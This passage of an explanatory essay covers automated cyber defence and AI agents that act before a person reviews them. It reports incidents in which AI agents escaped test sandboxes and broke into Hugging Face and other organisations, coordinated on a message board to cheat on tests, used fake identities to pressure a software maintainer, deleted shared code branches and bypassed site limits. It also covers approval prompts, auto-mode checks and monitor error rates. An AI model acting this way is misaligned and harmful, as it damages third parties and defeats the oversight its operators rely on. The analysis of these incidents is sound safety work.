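The NCSC is nevertheless planning a national system of AI agents to find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*. Computer Weekly reports that the agents might defend against weaknesses "without necessarily needing human intervention". The two positions are compatible if the agency solves Chismon's problem before it switches the agents on. It plans a research programme to try to solve it.

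An accident in July 2024 shows how much reach matters. CrowdStrike's security software runs deep inside Windows so that it can catch intruders, and the company regularly sends it new descriptions of attackers' behaviour. On 19 July an error in one of these updates made computers crash and fail to restart. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then it had disabled about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed treatment.

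The harm came from sending the same update to everyone almost at once. No attacker was involved, and the software hadn't isolated anything. Companies usually send updates this way because a customer without the latest description may miss a new attack. If CrowdStrike had first sent the update to 1% of those machines and waited an hour for reports, perhaps 85,000 would have crashed, and the others would have gone an hour without the new description. The company later adopted staged releases and gave customers more control over them.

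The accident also shows that withdrawing an order doesn't always undo its effects. An isolated laptop keeps one connection, so an analyst can release it remotely. Many of the crashed computers couldn't get online, so technicians had to repair them by hand. At 15 minutes each, 8.5 million repairs would take more than two million hours.

Defenders now face more pressure to install patches, the updates that fix security flaws, quickly. The NCSC warned in spring 2026 of a coming "patch wave", according to ThaiCERT's *National Cyber Security Centre warns that AI is accelerating vulnerability discovery* (2026). By November major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in single updates, the agency's head said in a speech quoted in Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026).

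That month outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that the Trump administration saw no sign that the outages were linked or caused by criminals. They add that the race to patch flaws found by AI can itself cause glitches. The US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to such patching, but that doesn't explain the other outages.

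A team that installs a patch without testing it does so for fear that an attacker will get in first. Containment can help here too. If a company can take a vulnerable server off the internet for a day, or restrict who may connect to it, it has a day to test the patch. By Kutscher's estimate, attackers now exploit flaws an average of about a week before a patch exists, so faster patching can't replace containment.

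### Striking back automatically

Defenders could also try to stop an attack at its source by disabling the computer it comes from or deleting the stolen data. Acting quickly can help, because attackers may abandon a server within hours. Some people also hope that the certainty of retaliation would deter attackers. But a system that counterattacks automatically has to identify its target within minutes, which is often the hardest part of the investigation.

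In 2014 Edward Snowden, the former NSA contractor who leaked many of the agency's documents, described a secret programme called MonsterMind to the journalist James Bamford for *Wired*. Snowden said it would look for the patterns of foreign cyberattacks in internet traffic entering the United States and block the attacks automatically. He said it could also strike back with no human involved. He objected that someone in China could make an attack seem to come from Russia, so that "we end up shooting back at a Russian hospital".

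The NSA declined to comment on MonsterMind, and no published document shows whether the agency finished the system, gave it the ability to counterattack or ever used it. A secret American directive of 2012, which Snowden had leaked earlier, required the president's approval for cyber operations likely to have significant consequences. An automatic counterattack on a hospital would be hard to reconcile with that rule, unless the president had approved such responses in advance. A 2018 directive made it easier for the armed forces to get approval.

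Defenders can blame a cyberattack on the wrong country. In February 1998, as the United States prepared for possible air strikes on Iraq, intruders got into Pentagon computers and officials suspected Baghdad. Within weeks, investigators traced the intrusions to two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had advised them. In 2018, malware containing clues that pointed to North Korea disrupted the computers of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. Researchers showed that some of the clues were forged, and in 2020 the United States charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

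In both cases people needed time to notice that the obvious answer was wrong. In the first few minutes, an automated system would have had little besides the misleading evidence. In 2026 it might also have treated a safety test as an attack, because AI models from several companies reached real outside systems during their developers' evaluations.

Attackers work through hijacked machines, so even a correct trace usually leads to a victim. In 2016 one group used hundreds of thousands of devices, such as home cameras and routers, to flood websites with traffic. A counterattack on the sources would have hit the devices' owners. In 2019 British and American agencies reported that Russian hackers had taken over an Iranian hacking group's servers and used them to attack other countries. A defender who struck back at those servers would have attacked Iran for something Russia did.

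Well-intentioned countermeasures can still harm bystanders. In 2003 someone released a worm, a program that spreads by itself, to remove another worm from infected computers and patch the flaw it had used. The traffic it created disrupted Air Canada's check-in and part of the US Navy's network. In 2014 Microsoft got a court's permission to take over internet domains that criminals were using. According to the domains' owner, the takeover cut off millions of legitimate addresses. The people behind that decision had time to deliberate, and a machine acting in seconds would have had even less chance to find out who else depended on the target.

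### Retaliation between states

Suppose country C fakes an attack by B on A, and A's system automatically disables a power company in B. B now sees a real attack, and its investigators will correctly trace it to A. If B's system also retaliates automatically, the two countries can be exchanging attacks before anyone in either country has looked at any evidence. As in Bereanu's loop of missile alarms, people can break the cycle most easily at the first step, but A has automated that step.

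A mistaken cyberattack needn't lead to war, because damaged computers are easier to replace than cities. But the side that was attacked can't be sure what the intrusion was for, since the access used to disable a server might also be preparation for a larger attack. In Schneider's war game, players were most willing to use nuclear weapons when they could hack the other side's nuclear command.

Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues describe a self-reinforcing cycle of security weaknesses in AI agents, problems of trust between people and machines, and escalation risks. An officer who trusts a defensive agent too much is less likely to notice that an enemy has deceived it. If the deception leads to a counterattack, the enemy's government has a reason to speed up its own responses.

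International law also leaves little room for an automatic response. A state may answer an unlawful act with countermeasures that would otherwise be illegal, but only against the state responsible. The countermeasures must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible, and the victim must normally first call on the other state to stop. A government that takes countermeasures against the wrong state breaks the law itself, even if it made an honest mistake.

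### The law on private counterattack

A private company has fewer rights to strike back than a government. The American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act bans access to other people's computers without permission and has no exception for victims who hack back. In 2015 Congress authorised companies to take "defensive measures" on their own systems, but excluded measures that give unauthorised access to someone else's system or substantially harm it. Bills introduced in 2017 and 2019 would have let victims, under some conditions, enter an attacker's network to identify the attacker or stop an attack, but neither became law. Britain's Computer Misuse Act also has no exception for retaliation.

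The limit these laws set is also sensible for automation. A company may isolate its own laptop at two in the morning because a mistake would affect its own employees, and it can apologise and reconnect them. If it disables a stranger's server, it can't know what the server was doing or restore it afterwards.

Governments can act against hijacked machines, but usually more slowly. In January 2025 the FBI announced that it had deleted malware linked to China from about 4,200 computers in the United States. It had first obtained warrants and tested that the deletion command wouldn't affect anything else. Japan passed a law in 2025 that lets its police and armed forces enter and disable servers used in attacks, normally with the prior approval of an independent body. Neither procedure would be fast enough to stop an intruder who reaches the next machine in 29 minutes. If containment has already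 stopped the intruder at the first machine, officials can take weeks to get a warrant.

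## AI agents that act before a person can review

Automatic containment is limited to a short list of actions, such as disconnecting a laptop from the network. An AI agent is a program in which a language model works out the steps towards a goal and carries them out. An agent can do almost anything its owner's account allows, including editing files, sending messages or deleting a database, often in seconds.

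Suppose an agent takes five seconds to prepare each command and its user takes thirty seconds to read one. If the agent asks permission every time, it spends 86% of its time waiting, so a user who wants the work finished has a reason to read less. Many users hurry even though a permission prompt, unlike a missile warning, has no deadline.

### Approving without reading

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, long asked users by default for approval before every file change and command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. Most commands are harmless, and someone who read them carefully would approve them too, so the high approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless.

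A better test involved 1,053 paid testers working on a coding task. Partway through each session, they received one prompt to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the prompt came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue probably explains some of that fall, but the testers who clicked fastest may also have been the most likely to reach a fiftieth prompt.

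An automatic check, in which another AI model judges each command, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so having a tester back up the check would have raised the total only to 89.6%.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that people don't have to supervise. The experiment compared the check with people approving prompts while doing other work, not with an expert reviewing one important change.

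Many users have stopped approving individual steps. According to Anthropic, 62% have at some point bypassed the approval checks or clicked "don't ask again" for typed commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. About 48% of users of the command-line version have written approval rules that allow almost any command.

Users let agents act without approval more often as they gain experience. According to a jc-aiwiki summary of a February 2026 Anthropic study, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in more than 40%. The Greek Courier's reprint of the study (2026) includes the caveat that manual approval was the default, so some of the rise may come from people finding a setting they already wanted. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users.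 Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* interprets this as a change in supervision, from approving each step to stepping in when something looks wrong. Stepping in works only if users are watching and the harm is slow enough to interrupt.

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans for whole tasks, compared with 3% of single commands. Some of those rejections are surely about taste rather than safety. But an agent that asks its user to approve one plan leaves them more attention for that decision than one that asks them to approve a hundred commands.

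### While the user is away

Agents differ most in what they do when nobody is there to answer.

| Design | While the user is away | What the user finds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop and wait | The agent does nothing | An unanswered prompt | Users switch the prompts off |
| Take only reversible actions | The agent edits files it can restore and avoids risky steps | Changes to keep or undo | The check may misjudge what is reversible |
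| Divert the task | A weaker model takes over | A possibly worse answer | Harmless requests get worse answers too |
| Proceed and report | The agent finishes the job | A report | The harm may already have happened |

Stopping for approval is safest if people leave the prompts on. But Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out that users can't start a large task and walk away, because the agent keeps asking for approval. Some users turn off the checks altogether, so a very cautious default can result in agents running with no checks.

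Auto mode comes closest to the second design. The agent can read files freely, and it can edit those in the project because version control stores earlier versions that the user can restore. The automatic check examines most other actions. For instance, if a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches", the check should stop it from deleting copies of the code on a shared server, since the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

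After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. It stops and asks a person after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, and if nobody can answer, the program ends. Anthropic says the agent therefore usually has to retry only once after a mistaken block.

The check has two stages and involves the same tradeoff between false alarms and missed cases as the thresholds for missile warnings. The first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of cases in which an agent had overstepped. Adding a slower second stage, which rechecked everything the first had flagged, reduced wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

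The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

The fourth design can be safer if the agent's finished work doesn't take effect immediately. The self-driving company Nuro runs research agents overnight that propose code changes for engineers to review in the morning. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who runs three or four sessions at once and checks in when needed. For work that affects other teams, Kai goes back to reviewing each step, because colleagues may act on a mistaken comment before anyone corrects it.

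### Switching to a weaker model

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model with strong hacking abilities, along with filters for dangerous requests. If a filter flags a cybersecurity request, for example, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead. Users don't have to wait for an Anthropic employee to judge the request, and those with bad intentions get less help.

After a false alarm, the user still gets an answer, though a worse one, so Anthropic can set the filters to act on fairly weak evidence. As a result, the filters flag many harmless requests. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the company was working to reduce these errors but intended to keep its generally aggressive approach.

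At first, some of the limits were secret. According to the model's documentation, quoted by Willison (2026), Fable 5 would answer requests about developing advanced AI models less effectively, without telling the user, instead of sending them to another model. A researcher whose experiment failed might have spent days looking for the cause in the wrong place. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes how AI researchers accused the company of "secret sabotage" and how it reversed the policy within days. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that these requests would now visibly go to Opus 4.8, and that software developers would also receive a reason.

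Users can also turn off automatic switching. According to Anthropic's help page, a flagged request then pauses the conversation until the user rewrites it or sends it to a weaker model. Switching is convenient for a quick question, but some people might prefer to find an overnight task unfinished than completed badly by a weaker model. However, users who turn switching off may have to pay for a mistaken refusal in some categories, including biology, where Anthropic says its filters make the fewest errors. Anthropic charges for these refusals in order to disrupt coordinated attacks on the filters.

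### A suspected password leak

Suppose an agent is cleaning up a company's code at 11 p.m. and finds a file of passwords on what appears to be a public page. The owner will be asleep until seven. The agent could disable the passwords, delete the file, or leave a message and wait.

| Action | If the leak is real | If it is a false alarm | What the owner can undo at seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel the passwords | Nobody can use them to log in again | Programs that rely on them fail overnight | Issue new passwords and restart the programs |
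| Delete the file | Anyone who has copied it can still log in, and evidence may be lost | The company may lose a file it needs | Restore the file, if there is a backup |
| Wait | An intruder has eight more hours | Nothing happens | Nothing needs undoing after a false alarm, but nobody can recall stolen data |

In an example with invented costs, the earlier formula gives very different thresholds for the two actions. Waiting overnight during a real leak costs $48,000 on average. Cancelling the passwords prevents all of that loss, and cancelling them by mistake costs $2,000, so the agent should cancel them if the chance of a real leak is above 4%. Deleting the file prevents only a quarter of the loss, and deleting it by mistake costs $36,000, so the agent should delete it only if the chance is above 75%.

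Once the agent has cancelled the passwords, deletion is much less urgent. The agent could hide the page from the public and leave the file for the owner to examine. If it also told the owner exactly what it had changed, the owner could restore service quickly after a false alarm.

The owner should decide most of this beforehand, including which passwords the agent may cancel on its own. The agent also shouldn't test a password by logging in with it. Under auto mode's rules, searching for and using credentials that the user never offered is a reason to block an action.

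Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data, faced this choice in July 2026 after AI agents broke in. It revoked the compromised keys while it was still investigating whether data had leaked, according to Darth Sahara (2026) in *ИИ-агент атаковал Hugging Face*.

### What agents did before anyone stepped in

OpenAI was using the agents to test how well its models could hack. It had disabled some of their safeguards and put them in an isolated environment, or sandbox. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find answers to the test. OpenAI says it hadn't intended this.

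*The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) summarises an outside investigation by the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents had coordinated on a message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI had several chances to notice earlier, including one in late May, when an internal team saw an agent using the board. *AI Agents Infiltrated Hugging Face Months Before Hack* (Cross, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had to rebuild about a third of its systems.

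Nobody could have approved such an attack step by step. Free Press Journal's *Explained* reports that Hugging Face, with help from AI, reconstructed more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions in hours. At thirty seconds each, a person would need about 142 hours to read them, or more than three working weeks.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing company.

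| Model | What happened before anyone stepped in | What people could still undo |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Obtained login details and access to several hundred rows of a company's data | The company could change the login details but not make the data secret again |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a harmful software package, which 15 real systems ran in about an hour | Removing the package protected new users, but not the systems that had run it |
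| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | The company could repair the weakness but not reverse the access |

The research model stopped by itself after finding evidence that its target was real. In the four runs with Opus 4.7, the model also recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, but carried on. Mythos 5 noted that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, then concluded that it was in a simulation. An agent's judgement may therefore stop the harm, but its owner can't rely on it.

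The public registry's automatic security system did part of what a person would have done by removing the harmful package after about an hour, long before Anthropic knew about it. By then, a security company's automatic scanner had made things worse. It had installed the package for inspection, which exposed the company's login details, and the model used these to get further into the company's systems.

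People took far longer to react. At least one of the break-ins dated from April, but Anthropic didn't start looking until 23 July. The two organisations it had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed anything. In August it found a fourth case, from January, that its first search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

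Britain's AI Security Institute had similar problems in tests where it deliberately gave agents internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. The institute reported 19 unauthorised actions when OpenAI's models were included, according to *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (Abdullahi, 2026).

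In the most serious case, an agent tried to add harmful code to a public software project. *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* (Alspach, 2026) quotes the institute's account that the agent created fake online identities to pressure the person in charge to accept the code. Requiring a person's approval gave the project a chance to stop the change, but the agent could try to pressure that person.

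These tests are weak evidence of how often ordinary products cause such harm. The developers had removed safeguards to measure what the models could do, and Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the actions. In its first review, Anthropic found six bad runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, while the British institute's rate was one in five. The institute had switched internet access on and counted any action outside the test's limits, whereas Anthropic counted only break-ins.

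Agents doing routine work also overstep. In Anthropic's internal records, one agent deleted shared branches of code after misreading an instruction, and another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. An engineer can often restore a branch from another copy and replace a token. In a later case, Claude tried to stop programs across about 2,000 parts of a computing system and delete training jobs using hundreds of chips. An automatic check flagged the commands before they ran. If they had run, engineers might have been able to restart the jobs, but any unsaved work would have been lost.

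Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Claude submitted real web forms and worked around site restrictions during tests and internal use. In response, Anthropic cut off live web access in its internal evaluations. A website's owner can delete a false submission, but only after learning that it is false.

### When agents respond to other agents

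More agents don't necessarily provide more supervision. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an explainer based on METR's findings, cites three agents that considered warning a person in their written reasoning. METR found no evidence that any of the roughly 1,200 agents tried to do so. The agents were all working on the same kind of test, and one that found a way to cheat could share it with the others.

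A separate agent with a different job may be more useful. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* explains that in Codex, OpenAI's programming product, a second agent can give final approval for actions that cross set limits. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, 5.83% of attempts to hijack an OpenAI model with hidden instructions succeeded with this reviewer, compared with 19.03% when the model had full access and no reviewer. OpenAI has since released a new version.

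Claude Code also checks work that one agent passes to another. Without that check, the second agent might treat the first agent's request as the user's own. When the work comes back, Claude Code checks it for signs that someone hijacked the second agent. If it finds any, it adds a warning but doesn't discard the result.

The incidents above are evidence that agents can spread a bad idea among themselves, and that an automatic defence can react in a way that helps an attacker. None of them involved rival agents provoking each other, as language models did in simulated wars.

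### Slowing the hazard itself

Agent designers usually take the speed of the technology as given and limit what an agent may do before a person returns. AI companies can also slow the technology down by choosing when to start using their next model. People responding to a missile alarm have no similar option because they can't lengthen the missile's flight.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, argued that developers should improve AI more slowly and "make wise use of the time we gain". In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed laws that would include limits on how fast AI systems can improve their successors. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days for AI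 companies generally.

The wait doesn't depend on a sensor or filter to detect the danger first. However, it also delays research with models that turn out to be harmless. A company that waits alone may fall behind its rivals, which is one reason to require the wait by law.

Making researchers wait before using each new AI model may delay AI development only slightly. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, added such a wait to a forecasting model of how AI might speed up its own development. In the forecasting model, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126. Researchers lose little during each wait because they can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

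In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the 14 days far too short and assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude will follow once AI begins to improve itself rapidly. The waits would then add only 84 days, even if all work stopped during each one. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) considers the proposal a step in the right direction but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and probably an agreement with China.

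Two weeks could still be enough to find a specific problem if someone looks for it. Anthropic took months to discover that its models had broken into real systems, but once it started looking, it found three incidents by the next day. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in a comment about earlier slowdowns that companies need to use the extra time to build "serious preventative controls".

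Anthropic had done some of this after the July incidents. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company stopped some riskier training for several weeks while it added real-time monitoring and strengthened its sandboxes. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old job. Some of the training was still on hold in September because the reviews or new monitoring tools weren't finished. The 14-day wait, by contrast, ends on a fixed date, even if nobody has finished checking the model.
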